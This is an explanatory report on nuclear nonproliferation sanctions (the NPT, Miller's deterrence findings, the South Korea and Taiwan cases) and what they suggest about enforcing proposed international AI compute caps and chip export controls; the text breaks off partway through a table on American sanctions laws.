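# Sanctions on States Seeking Nuclear Weapons as a Precedent for Enforcing AI Agreements

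## What would sanctions have to achieve against a nuclear or AI programme?

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, aid or travel that one or more states impose on another to change its behaviour. Since the 1970s governments have used them repeatedly against states that were trying to build nuclear weapons. Some of those states gave up and others built the bomb anyway, and scholars still disagree about how much the sanctions contributed to either result. Researchers have now drafted international agreements to limit the most advanced artificial intelligence, and sanctions are often the first penalty they name for a state that breaks the rules. Nobody has tried enforcing an AI agreement this way. The closest precedent is the nuclear record, in which outside powers also wanted a government to give up something it thought vital to its security.

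Nonproliferation sanctions are economic or political penalties meant to stop a state from acquiring nuclear weapons. The state or coalition that threatens or imposes them is called the sender, and the state it hopes to influence is called the target. A sender may cut off aid, refuse to sell reactor fuel, stop buying oil, freeze bank accounts or block loans.

Threatened sanctions are penalties that a sender announces for something the target has not yet done, while imposed sanctions are already in force. In 1994 the United States Congress made economic penalties automatic for any state that tested a bomb, other than the five recognised nuclear powers. These penalties were only a threat until India tested in May 1998 and the United States imposed them. Successful threats are hard to count because they leave almost no evidence.

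### The nuclear bargain

Most states that have renounced nuclear weapons did so in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It took effect in 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. It has 191 parties, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, If Anyone Builds It's model AI treaty, which borrows heavily from nuclear arms control.

The NPT is a trade between two groups of states. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept their weapons, and promised not to help anyone else get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts material from civilian plants into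 bombs. In return, these states kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. Article III also bars parties from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea signed it but announced in 2003 that it was leaving, which any party can do with three months' notice. A state outside the treaty doesn't break it by building a bomb, so the countries that imposed economic sanctions on India and Pakistan relied on their own laws and policies. The treaty is also under strain among its parties, who hold a review conference every five years. The 2026 conference ended without agreement on an outcome document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways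 to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

The NPT contains no list of penalties. If a member cheats, the route to sanctions runs through other bodies:

1. IAEA inspectors report a problem to the agency's director general, who takes it to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 states.
2. If the Board finds that the state has not complied with its safeguards agreement, it reports the matter to the UN Security Council.
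3. The Council can then order sanctions that bind every UN member, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. That takes nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of the five permanent members, who are also the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises.

Each step after the inspectors' report is a political decision, and at the last step a single permanent member of the Security Council can use its veto to protect itself or a friendly state. Governments often impose sanctions without waiting for the Council. The United States in particular has imposed many on its own, some of them years before the Council acted or in cases where it never did.

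### Five outcomes that people call success

Much of the disagreement over whether sanctions "work" comes from people using the word for different results, at least five of which are worth distinguishing.

- Deterring a start. A government that might have wanted nuclear weapons never opens a programme, because it expects sanctions if it does.
- Slowing. The programme goes on, but it takes more years or more money, since the target has to smuggle parts or learn to make them.
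- Capping. The target stops at some level. It might keep a plant for enrichment (the process that turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or, taken further, bomb material) but limit how far it enriches. Or it might keep a small arsenal and stop testing.
- Reversing. The target ends its weapons programme or dismantles weapons it already has, a decision usually known as nuclear reversal.
- Punishing as a warning. The sender no longer expects this target to change, and keeps up the sanctions so that other governments see what defiance costs.

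*Who "Won" Libya?*, a study of Libya's decision to disarm by the political scientists Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, uses an older classification that overlaps with this one. It comes from Alexander George and William Simons, who divided demands by size. A type A demand asks an opponent to stop short of its goal, which is close to a cap. A type B demand asks it to undo what it has done, which is a reversal. A type C demand asks for a change in the government itself. No one lists regime change as a nonproliferation outcome, but target governments often suspect that the sender really wants it, and that suspicion affects how they respond to the smaller demands.

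Slowing and warning do not fit that scheme, because neither requires the target to comply. A state that cannot buy centrifuge parts builds fewer centrifuges whatever its leaders think of the sanctions. Capping and reversal require the target's government to decide to comply.

People who agree on the facts about Iran can still disagree about whether sanctions worked, because they can judge them by different outcomes. The Security Council first imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme in December 2006, when Iran was already enriching uranium, so they came too late to deter it from starting. They look much more successful as a way of getting a cap, since Iran agreed in 2015 with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to limit its programme, and sanctions relief followed in January 2016. Someone who wanted the programme reversed would still call the result a failure, because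 Iran kept its enrichment plants under the deal. Whether the sanctions slowed the programme depends on how fast one thinks it would have advanced without them, and any effect as a warning would have to be seen in other countries. The United States left the deal in 2018. According to Perry World House's summary, American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and coerce it into negotiating the programme away had not succeeded by November 2026.

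### The compliance test

When the sender wants a cap or a reversal, it has to make compliance the better choice in the eyes of the target's leaders. Jentleson and Whytock put the condition in words: a strategy is most likely to succeed if the costs of noncompliance and the benefits of compliance together outweigh the benefits of noncompliance and the costs of compliance. Written out, the target gives in if

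costs of defiance + benefits of compliance > benefits of defiance + costs of compliance.

For sanctions to work, the costs of defiance and the benefits of compliance must together outweigh the benefits of defiance and the costs of compliance. The costs of defiance are what the sanctions take away, plus the risk of something worse. The benefits of compliance are whatever the sender offers beyond lifting the sanctions, such as trade, aid or a promise of protection. The benefits of defiance are what the weapon is worth to the target in safety from attack, regional standing and popularity at home. The costs of compliance include lost face, wasted investment and the anger of the generals and scientists who built the programme. All four depend on the target's own judgement, so a sender may overestimate how much its sanctions hurt.

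Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values a bomb at 60 and would lose another 15 by giving up its programme. The sender's sanctions cost it 40, and the sender offers a trade deal worth 20 if it complies. Complying would end the sanctions and secure the deal, a gain of 60, but the government would give up 75, so it holds out. The table varies this example one change at a time.

| Situation | Costs of defiance + benefits of compliance | Benefits of defiance + costs of compliance | Result |
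|---|---|---|---|
| First offer | 40 + 20 = 60 | 60 + 15 = 75 | Holds out |
| Heavier sanctions | 60 + 20 = 80 | 60 + 15 = 75 | Gives in |
| Heavier sanctions, but the target sees only a 3 in 4 chance that the sender will keep its word | 45 + 15 = 60 | 60 + 15 = 75 | Holds out |
| Heavier sanctions, but the leaders think disarming will cost them power | 60 + 20 = 80 | 60 + 100 = 160 | Holds out |
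| Same heavy sanctions, only threatened, before any programme exists | 30 + 20 = 50 | 30 + 5 = 35 | Never starts |

The sanctions in the third row are as heavy as those in the second, but the target holds out because it doubts that complying would end them. Sanctions that continue either way give it no reason to comply. An assurance is the sender's promise that a target that complies will get relief and will not be punished anyway. In this example, a one-in-four doubt about the assurance cancels the whole effect of raising the sanctions by half.

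In the last row, the government believes there is an even chance that the sender will carry out its threat, so sanctions of 60 count as 30. But the bomb is also worth only 30, because the government sees an even chance that the programme would ever produce one, and it has almost nothing to give up. A threat that the target only half believes can therefore achieve more than full sanctions a decade later. States deterred in this way never appear in lists of sanctions cases, so those lists over-represent the hardest targets (a selection effect).

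Jentleson and Whytock name three things a sender has to get right, each of which corresponds to something in the table. The first is proportionality, which means keeping the demand in line with the means. They treat the step from changing a policy to changing a regime, as in the fourth row, as the crucial threshold. The second is reciprocity, which means that both sides understand which concession earns which reward, so that the sender gives neither too little too late nor too much too soon. The third is coercive credibility, which means that the target believes refusal will have consequences. Superior strength alone does not provide this credibility. In the cases of coercive diplomacy (threats and limited force, short of full-scale war) that they take from earlier scholars, the United States always took a leading part and faced a weaker opponent, yet failed more often than it succeeded.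 They also think success is more likely when other major powers support the effort and opposition at home is limited.

Their other set of factors lies inside the target country. Sanctions damage its economy, but the few people who decide whether to pursue the bomb may feel very little of that damage. Business leaders, officers and party elites can act as a "transmission belt" that carries the pressure to the top, or as a "circuit breaker" that stops it. An outside threat can even help a ruler by providing an excuse for repression and giving the public a reason to rally. In terms of the test, sanctions can raise the benefits of defiance as well as its costs.

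The test cannot predict outcomes if its values are inferred only from what the target did, because any outcome then fits: a state that gave in must have felt enough pressure, and a state that held out must have wanted the bomb more. The test becomes useful when there is independent evidence for at least some of the values, such as trade figures, records of internal debate, or a change in the military threat the state faced.

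### Why the question arises for AI

Scher, Abecassis and two co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, set out one of the most detailed AI agreements so far in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They argue that developers are on course to build artificial superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, before anyone knows how to make it safe, and that the result could be human extinction. If they are right, a halt by only some countries is of limited use. They estimate that an American pause would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

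Any such plan therefore needs a way to deal with states that break an AI agreement, or that stay outside it and do what it forbids. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join once they understand the risks, partly for security and access to permitted AI, and they mention sanctions for states that need more pressure. They acknowledge that the political will for all this does not yet exist.

The proposed rule is a cap on training compute, the amount of computation used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, with each FLOP being a single arithmetic operation on a computer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which also proposes a compute cap, argues that this measure is practical because regulators can limit computation before a model exists, whereas tests for dangerous abilities come afterwards and can miss dangers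 nobody thought to look for. Compute is an imperfect stand-in for a model's abilities, since better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times the permitted maximum to train.

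The comparison with nuclear weapons rests mostly on hardware. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, much as a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and very few companies can make those chips. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each good that the main nuclear suppliers' group controls, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies.

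### The enforcement steps in two proposals

Sanctions are the second step in the 2025 draft's sequence of responses. A coalition led by the United States and China would start with export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them, aimed mainly at states outside the agreement. If those controls failed, or if someone were found to be working towards superintelligence, members would turn to diplomacy and economic sanctions. The next step would be stronger disruption of the violator's programme, called "Protective Actions", which Scher and colleagues describe as a last resort.

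A member state that suspects another of a violation notifies it. The accused state then has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that does not settle the matter, the complainant can go to the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions. Except in emergencies, the drafters want states to try trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before any Protective Action.

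Because the Council can only "call for" sanctions, they would still depend on national governments and possibly on a Security Council vote. The drafters model this power on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose council can recommend penalties and refer a case to the UN, and they expect that their Council's recommendations could also go to the UN. The articles on disputes and Protective Actions leave open how heavy the sanctions should be, who would have to join them and when they would end. A state that takes a Protective Action has to publish the conditions under which it will stop, but there is no matching duty for sanctions. This is odd, because the compliance test depends heavily on the target's belief that compliance brings relief.

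The model treaty from If Anyone Builds It lists the same penalties but leaves decisions on them to a fifteen-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members. The council would decide most matters by majority, including whether to inspect suspected sites. The 2025 draft requires consensus for such an inspection, so either the United States or China could block one.

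Belfield proposes a narrower measure, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT. An international AI agency would develop safety standards and monitor compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Members would agree not to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later complied could have its access reconsidered, and Belfield presents the arrangement as a reward for cooperation as well as a penalty. The agreement needs only a few participants to start, because the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would also affect little ordinary commerce, since Belfield and co-authors estimate that the chips in question are less than 1 percent of all high-end chips.

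Part of the reasoning is that these chips are hard to stockpile, because new generations arrive so quickly that a state cut off from supply soon falls behind even if it bought heavily beforehand. Belfield concedes that the agreement would reward smuggling, domestic chip industries and training methods that use less computation. Countries the agreement disadvantages could resent it as they resent the NPT, and China might see it as one more hostile measure. Belfield replies that American export controls, which began in October 2022, already block China's access to advanced chips, so a way to regain access would be an improvement.

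Like an oil embargo or a banking ban, a chip cut-off puts economic pressure on a state that defies an agreement. It also deprives the state of the chips it needs to continue, so it could slow an AI violator whose leaders never change their minds. Controls on enrichment equipment are the nuclear equivalent.

### AI agreements as of December 2026

As of December 2026, no known agreement between states limits the development of advanced AI and backs the limit with sanctions. Existing agreements have other purposes. The Council of Europe's legally binding convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By June, 21 parties had signed it (Council of Europe, 2026), and the European Union ratified it on 15 May (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). In July, 29 states including China and Russia signed a treaty founding a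 World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. China describes the organization's aims as international cooperation and global governance (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*).

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is the text closest to the concerns of the 2025 draft. Nine governments and nine companies signed it on 9 November, promising common methods for evaluating advanced models, better incident reporting, and ways for developers to shut their systems down. The declaration sets no penalty for a state that does none of this, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

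In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). CBS News described the result of the same talks as a safety channel (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 20 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

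A channel for talks falls far short of a cap enforced by penalties. At a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with systems for evaluation and verification (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). At the same meeting, the United States opposed new international structures for governing AI (Pandey, *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards*, 2026). The United States has been the most active user of sanctions in the nuclear cases, and an AI agreement would be hard to enforce without its support.

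### The nuclear cases

Eight states make up most of the relevant nuclear record. The dates below are those of the first major sanctions or threats that bore on each programme, though several of these states had been under sanctions for other reasons before then. Senders acted against Libya and South Africa mainly over terrorism and apartheid, which makes it harder to credit nonproliferation sanctions with what happened later. Only South Korea and Taiwan faced their decisive threats while there was still little to dismantle. ("Reprocessing" in the table is the extraction of plutonium, the other bomb material, from used reactor fuel.)

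| State | First major sanctions or threats | Programme at that point |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1974, Canada ends nuclear cooperation; 1998, US economic sanctions | Had exploded a device in 1974; tested weapons in 1998 |
| South Korea | 1975, threats only | Early planning; arranging to buy a French reprocessing plant |
| Taiwan | 1976–77, threats only | Research reactor running; small-scale reprocessing work |
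| South Africa | 1977, UN arms embargo over apartheid | Pilot enrichment plant running and test shafts dug; no finished bomb |
| Pakistan | 1979, US aid cut-off | Enrichment plant under construction; no bomb |
| Libya | 1986, broad US sanctions over terrorism | Research stage; no working enrichment plant |
| North Korea | October 2006, UN sanctions | First nuclear test days earlier |
| Iran | December 2006, UN sanctions | Small-scale enrichment; no bomb |

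## How often have sanctions stopped states from getting nuclear weapons?

Sanctions have seldom ended a nuclear weapons programme once it has begun. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), the political scientist Nicholas Miller counted 22 cases in which the United States used sanctions against a state already working on a bomb. The sanctions succeeded in three of them, or about 14 percent. The failures include the sanctions on South Africa from 1975 to 1982, on Pakistan in 1977–78 and on North Korea since 2002. Saunders, Coe and colleagues debate the book with Miller in *Roundtable XI-9* (2019).

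Most programmes still ended without a weapon. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) lists 17 states that pursued nuclear weapons from 1954 onwards, of which only seven got any. Sanctions don't account for all of the other ten cases. Iraq, for instance, was probably a few years from a crude weapon when it lost the Gulf War of 1990–91, and inspectors then dismantled its programme.

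Miller thinks the figure of three in 22 badly understates what sanctions have achieved, because it leaves out governments that might have wanted a bomb but never started a program. His argument is the main reason to think that nonproliferation sanctions have worked in more than a few cases, though it has some gaps.

### Success rates for sanctions in general

The best-known count of sanctions of all kinds is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. Its 1990 edition scores 115 cases since the First World War on how far the sender got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed. It rates about a third of them successful.

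In 1997, Robert Pape re-examined the 40 cases counted as successes and accepted only five, less than 5 percent of the 115 cases overall. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the rejected cases, and in another eight he found no evidence that the target had conceded anything.

Miller's 14 percent falls between these figures, but the comparison is loose. Hufbauer and his co-authors included many cases with modest demands, such as the release of a prisoner, while a government that gives up a nuclear programme may think it is giving up its safety. Miller's sample is also so small that one more success would have raised his rate to 18 percent. He counts sanctions as failures if they delayed a bomb by several years but did not end the programme, although he thinks such delays can be valuable because they leave time for a new leader, a safer region or a better offer.

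Both older studies dealt mainly with imposed sanctions. T. Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Valentin Krustev later assembled 888 cases from 1971 to 2000, including threats that the sender never carried out. In these data, success tends to go with heavy costs for the target and the involvement of international institutions, whether the sender only threatens sanctions or imposes them. Researchers wanted data on threats because every count of imposed sanctions has the same problem.

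### The selection effect

A government that backs down when threatened with sanctions never appears in a list of sanctions cases. Most of the governments that go ahead expected the penalty and thought the bomb was worth it, so it isn't surprising that few change course once sanctions begin. Matthew Fuhrmann, a reviewer of Miller's book, compares this to judging a speed limit only by the drivers who were fined, which ignores the many others who slowed down to avoid a fine.

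Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 states would start a weapons programme if nobody threatened them. A sender announces that it will sanction any state that does, and 30 of them decide against it. The other ten start, the sender sanctions them all, and one gives up. Anyone who studies only the imposed sanctions will find one success in ten, even though the policy as a whole stopped 31 of the 40 states.

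| Situation | Would start without a threat | Deterred | Start and face sanctions | Then stop | Visible success rate | Stopped in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender announces sanctions, and most states take notice | 40 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 31 of 40 |
| Sender announces sanctions, and nobody takes notice | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 1 of 10 |
| Sender gives no warning, then imposes sanctions on everyone | 40 | 0 | 40 | 31 | 78% | 31 of 40 |

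The first two rows have the same visible success rate, although the policy worked very well in one and was nearly useless in the other. In the third row, the sender surprises all 40 states with sanctions after they have started their programmes. If the same 31 give in, the visible rate is 78 percent, but the final result is no better than in the first row. In practice, fewer than 31 would probably give in, since a running programme is harder to abandon than a plan. A well-advertised threat can therefore make sanctions look less successful while saving the sender the trouble of imposing them.

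Defenders of a failed policy can also use this reasoning as an excuse, by claiming that the policy deterred many states whose interest in nuclear weapons was never observed. The claim therefore needs evidence that such states exist.

### Miller's evidence

Miller (2014) argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that a threat of sanctions deters a state only if the threat is credible and the state is vulnerable to sanctions. He drew on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions episodes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

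American threats to sanction states seeking nuclear weapons became more credible in the 1970s. Before 1964 the United States rarely threatened anyone over nuclear weapons, and it did not threaten France, which first tested a bomb in 1960. In the mid-1970s Congress passed laws that committed the country to cutting off economic and military support for states that took certain steps towards a bomb. Miller treats the years after 1976 as the period of credible threats.

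A state's vulnerability to sanctions depends on how much it relies on the United States. In Miller's theory, that reliance includes trade, economic and military aid, and American troops stationed in the country. A state with a lot of all three has much to lose, and Miller thinks it is also more likely to share American views about who should have nuclear weapons.

If the threat of sanctions deters states, dependence on the United States should have discouraged nuclear programmes more after the new laws than before. The laws should have made little difference if dependent states avoid nuclear weapons only because they are friendly with Washington or feel safe. Miller found that dependent states have been less likely to start programmes since the late 1970s, and that sanctions imposed on existing programmes in the same period mostly failed. In the doctoral dissertation behind the article, Miller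 (2014) concluded that deterrence largely accounts for the fall in the number of new programmes.

The states that pursued weapons after the change were Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Libya. They had little American trade or aid to lose, so American sanctions could do little to hurt them. According to Miller's reply to his reviewers, no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme since the late 1970s, though South Korea and Taiwan had both done so earlier.

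The direction of this result is more reliable than any estimate of its size, because so few states have ever started a nuclear weapons programme. Miller's 2017 article uses similar data for 1954 to 2000, covering about 6,200 country-years (one country observed for one year), and his percentages imply roughly 15 programme starts. With so few starts, a single case can change the results considerably. In one of his simpler models of whether nuclear energy programmes lead to weapons programmes, the estimated effect was close to statistical significance, but it was far from significant after he removed Iran. His finding about deterrence rests on a similarly small number of events.

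The threat of sanctions also has little force against a government that expects to keep its programme secret. Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments covering 15 states that were seeking weapons. The assessments underestimated the programme 52 percent of the time when the state had no power reactor running or under construction, but only 15 percent of the time when it had one. Declassified assessments may not be typical, but the gap is large. Reactors are hard to hide because they are large and involve foreign suppliers and inspectors. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology almost unnoticed, and in 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there. States seeking weapons faced American sanctions in 29 percent of years when they had a nuclear energy programme, and in 9 percent when they did not.

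### States that held back: Sweden and Japan

Sweden shows how a state can become dependent on a supplier without intending to. The government started its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb, with plutonium as a by-product of electricity. But its reactors used heavy water from the United States, and military use would have gone against the spirit of the supply agreement. By 1963 Swedish officials had also worked out that reactors running on enriched uranium would be cheaper. That fuel would have to come from the United States, which required inspections and was keeping the price low to encourage this choice.

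Sweden considered building a bomb but never made a full attempt. Miller calls its reliance on American supplies a significant reason, though not the only one. This happened more than a decade before the sanctions laws, so it is evidence that dependence gives a supplier leverage, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the laws.

Japan had many reasons not to build nuclear weapons, including American protection and strong public opposition, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects. It also had a large nuclear industry that needed foreign uranium. After North Korea's 2006 test, Japanese industry officials opposed even discussing a bomb because it might harm their plans to reprocess fuel. They fit what Jentleson and Whytock call a "transmission belt", a domestic group that passes outside pressure on to its government, and they acted before any other country had made a specific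 threat.

### South Korea and Taiwan

In Miller's theory, sanctions can stop a programme that is already under way if the government underestimated how likely or how severe they would be. He thinks South Korea and Taiwan underestimated the likelihood, since both started before the American laws existed. Iraq, and for a time Iran, underestimated the severity, since they faced broad international sanctions instead of American ones alone.

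South Korea became interested in a bomb because it doubted that the United States would keep defending it. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of the two infantry divisions it kept in South Korea to protect it from North Korea. The South Korean government began planning a weapon and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France to supply the plutonium.

In 1975 the United States set out to stop France from selling South Korea a reprocessing plant. South Korea relied on the United States for its first nuclear power plant and the fuel to run it, and the 1973 oil crisis had made imported energy expensive. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, whom Miller cites, judged that a nuclear cut-off would have wrecked the country's plans for energy independence. Canada added that it would not supply power reactors unless South Korea gave up the reprocessing plant. American officials also said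 that the alliance was at risk. South Korea dropped the French deal in January 1976, and that May the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, warned his South Korean counterpart that the United States would review the whole relationship if weapons work continued. According to Miller, the weapons programme ended in the late 1970s.

Taiwan began its weapons work after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It imported more than 80 percent of its energy, mostly as oil, and was counting on new nuclear plants, which ran on American fuel, to reduce that dependence. When Washington demanded changes to Taiwan's nuclear programme in 1976 and 1977, Taiwan gave way. According to an account that Miller quotes, most of the Taiwanese officials who met in 1977 to discuss the response said that Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled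 the fuel.

In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, left for the United States with evidence that Taiwan had resumed weapons work. The United States applied pressure a second time, and Taiwan shut down its large research reactor. The United States had by then switched diplomatic recognition to Beijing, in 1979, and let its defence treaty with Taiwan lapse the following year. Taiwan had complied in the 1970s and still lost its formal alliance, for reasons that had little to do with its nuclear work. By the logic of the compliance test, that loss gave Taiwan more use for a bomb and left it with less American protection to lose.

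No one can measure how much economic sanctions contributed to this, because the various threats were made together. Miller gives a key role to threats of abandonment and aid cuts, and describes the threat to nuclear supplies as another potent factor. In Taiwan's case, officials are at least on record discussing fuel. For South Korea, the evidence about fuel is largely later scholars' judgements of what the country stood to lose.

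The threat to withdraw military protection was probably stronger than the threat to cut off fuel. Both governments wanted nuclear weapons because they feared an attack that the United States might not help them resist. Either measure would punish defiance, but losing American protection would also undermine the purpose of the programme, because the country would have to face North Korea or China alone for years before it had a usable weapon. Only a protector can make this threat, so the United States could never have used it against Iran or North Korea, which had no American protection to lose.

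Jacob (2023) compared Taiwan with Iraq, Libya and Iran, and likewise found that sanctions were sometimes a significant intermediate cause, either because they limited a programme's resources or because they changed the state's reasons for having it. The second explanation fits South Korea and Taiwan better, because neither had yet lost much materially when it gave in.

### Objections to the deterrence argument

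Several things changed in the 1970s besides American law. The NPT took effect in 1970, and a few years later the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common limits on nuclear sales. Fuhrmann suggests that the difference Miller finds between the periods before and after 1976 may partly reflect the treaty's influence. Miller replies that the treaty had little effect on its own. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, and many of the countries that most worried Washington, including West Germany, Japan and Brazil, did not ratify it at first. When he included treaty membership and dependence on the United States in one model, each reduced the odds that a state would seek the bomb.

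Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, raises the suppliers' group as a possible explanation. Miller has a good answer. The Soviet Union, Japan and the big European exporters all belonged to the group, so its export limits should have held back states of every alignment, but new programmes stopped only among states aligned with the United States.

That answer doesn't deal with the possibility that American protection, rather than the fear of losing American trade and aid, kept those states from wanting a bomb. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) offers a rival explanation based not on sanctions but on the threat a state faces, its power relative to its enemies and the protection it gets from allies. American troops count towards dependence in Miller's theory, so a highly dependent state may be vulnerable to sanctions, well protected, or both. South Korea and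 Taiwan started programmes while under American protection, which counts against a simple version of the rival explanation, but they had reason at the time to doubt that the protection would last. The safest reading of Miller's result is that dependence on the United States, in all its forms, discouraged states from starting programmes. It is much weaker evidence that a purely economic threat would have done the same.

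Macdonald also notes that Miller often infers what governments believed from what they did. Taiwan may have taken the early American threats seriously but continued its weapons work anyway, because it expected the United States to abandon it in any case or thought it could hide the work. Miller agrees that more evidence from inside these governments would have improved the book. He relied on other historians where he lacked documents or could not read the language.

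The historian Jayita Sarkar doubts that the American threat was as firm as Miller suggests. The Carter administration kept sending reactor fuel to India after a 1978 law that should have stopped it, and Washington overlooked Pakistan's programme while it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Sarkar also argues that the economic troubles of the 1970s left the United States less able to hurt its allies. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven, but he points to South Korea and Taiwan as proof that the United States could still coerce its allies. He adds that European allies exported enrichment or reprocessing technology to seven countries before 1980, with no clear cases of their governments doing so afterwards.

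The exceptions weaken Miller's account of credibility, since other governments could see that the United States might not punish a useful friend. But they evidently did not destroy that credibility, because no closely aligned state sought nuclear weapons in the hope of similar treatment. This may be partly because India and Pakistan had something to offer that most American allies did not, or depended less on the United States.

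Andrew Coe accepts that American sanctions were effective but thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. He argues that if the United States had let its friends build bombs, the Soviet Union would have let its own friends do the same, and both would have lost influence. So the two rivals cooperated to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. After China's 1964 test, an American government committee had similarly concluded that prevention would work only with Soviet help. Miller disputes some of Coe's history, particularly how far France's bomb, rather than China's, pushed Washington into a stricter policy. Still, Miller's data come from a time when the Soviet Union mostly wanted the same outcome as the United States.

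American politics also mattered. Bell et al. (2023) attribute the country's success against the spread of nuclear weapons to its military and economic power and to a domestic consensus that made its long-term commitments believable. Miller (2019) later warned that sanctions would remain useful only if states that made a deal got prompt and meaningful relief.

### A later test of sanctions on running programmes

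*The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics 2021) returned to the states that sanctions had failed to deter. This working paper tracks the number and size of each state's enrichment and reprocessing plants from year to year between 1945 and 2012, and compares the changes with ten policies that other countries used the year before. Most earlier studies recorded only whether a state eventually got the bomb or gave up, which can happen decades after a sanction. The paper's sanctions data come from Morgan and co-authors' dataset, so they include threats of sanctions.

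In years when a weapons-seeking state faced nuclear sanctions, it went on to cut back its plants 6 percent of the time and to expand them 16 percent of the time. In years without such sanctions, the figures were 9 percent and 14 percent. In both groups, there was no change more than three-quarters of the time.

Petrovics reads this as a sign that sanctions can backfire, since pressure may convince a government that it needs a bomb to protect itself. The paper's fuller statistical model, which accounts for the other policies and the period, doesn't support so strong a claim. In that model, nuclear sanctions have no statistically significant effect in either direction, while military clashes significantly increase the likelihood of both expansion and cutbacks. The result for sanctions is close to what Miller found for programmes under way, using a different method and a finer measure. The analysis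 doesn't test his claim about deterrence, because it covers only states that already had a weapons programme.

The paper also covers effects only one year ahead, and Petrovics acknowledges that sanctions might take longer to work as their costs add up. Some plants may also have closed for technical or commercial reasons.

Agreements to cooperate on civilian nuclear energy did best. They were associated with about 80 percent higher odds of a cutback the following year, and Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation is more effective than coercion. But a state that is already losing interest in a bomb is more willing to accept the inspections that often come with these agreements, and suppliers would rather sell to a state they trust. Some of the cutbacks would therefore have happened without an agreement, so selection may make rewards look more effective than they are, just as it makes threats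 look less effective than they are.

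## Why did Pakistan and India keep their nuclear weapons despite sanctions?

Pakistan and India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and have kept them since, although American law had threatened penalties for such tests since 1977. Both are holdouts, meaning targets that keep their programmes despite sanctions. But the sanctions were often lighter and shorter than the laws behind them suggest. For most of the 1980s, while Pakistan was working towards its first bomb, the United States gave it more than $500 million a year in aid.

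### Three American laws

Between 1976 and 1985, Congress passed three measures to cut off American support for states seeking nuclear weapons. *Confrontation and Retreat*, Hathaway's history of the 1998 sanctions for the Arms Control Association, describes what triggered each law. *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (Highsmith, 2023) explains the waivers.

| Law | Trigger | What it cut off | How a president could avoid it |
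|---|---|---|---|
| Symington amendment (1976) | Trading in uranium enrichment technology outside international safeguards | Most American aid | Waive it, if a cut-off would seriously harm vital American interests and the country promised not to build a bomb |
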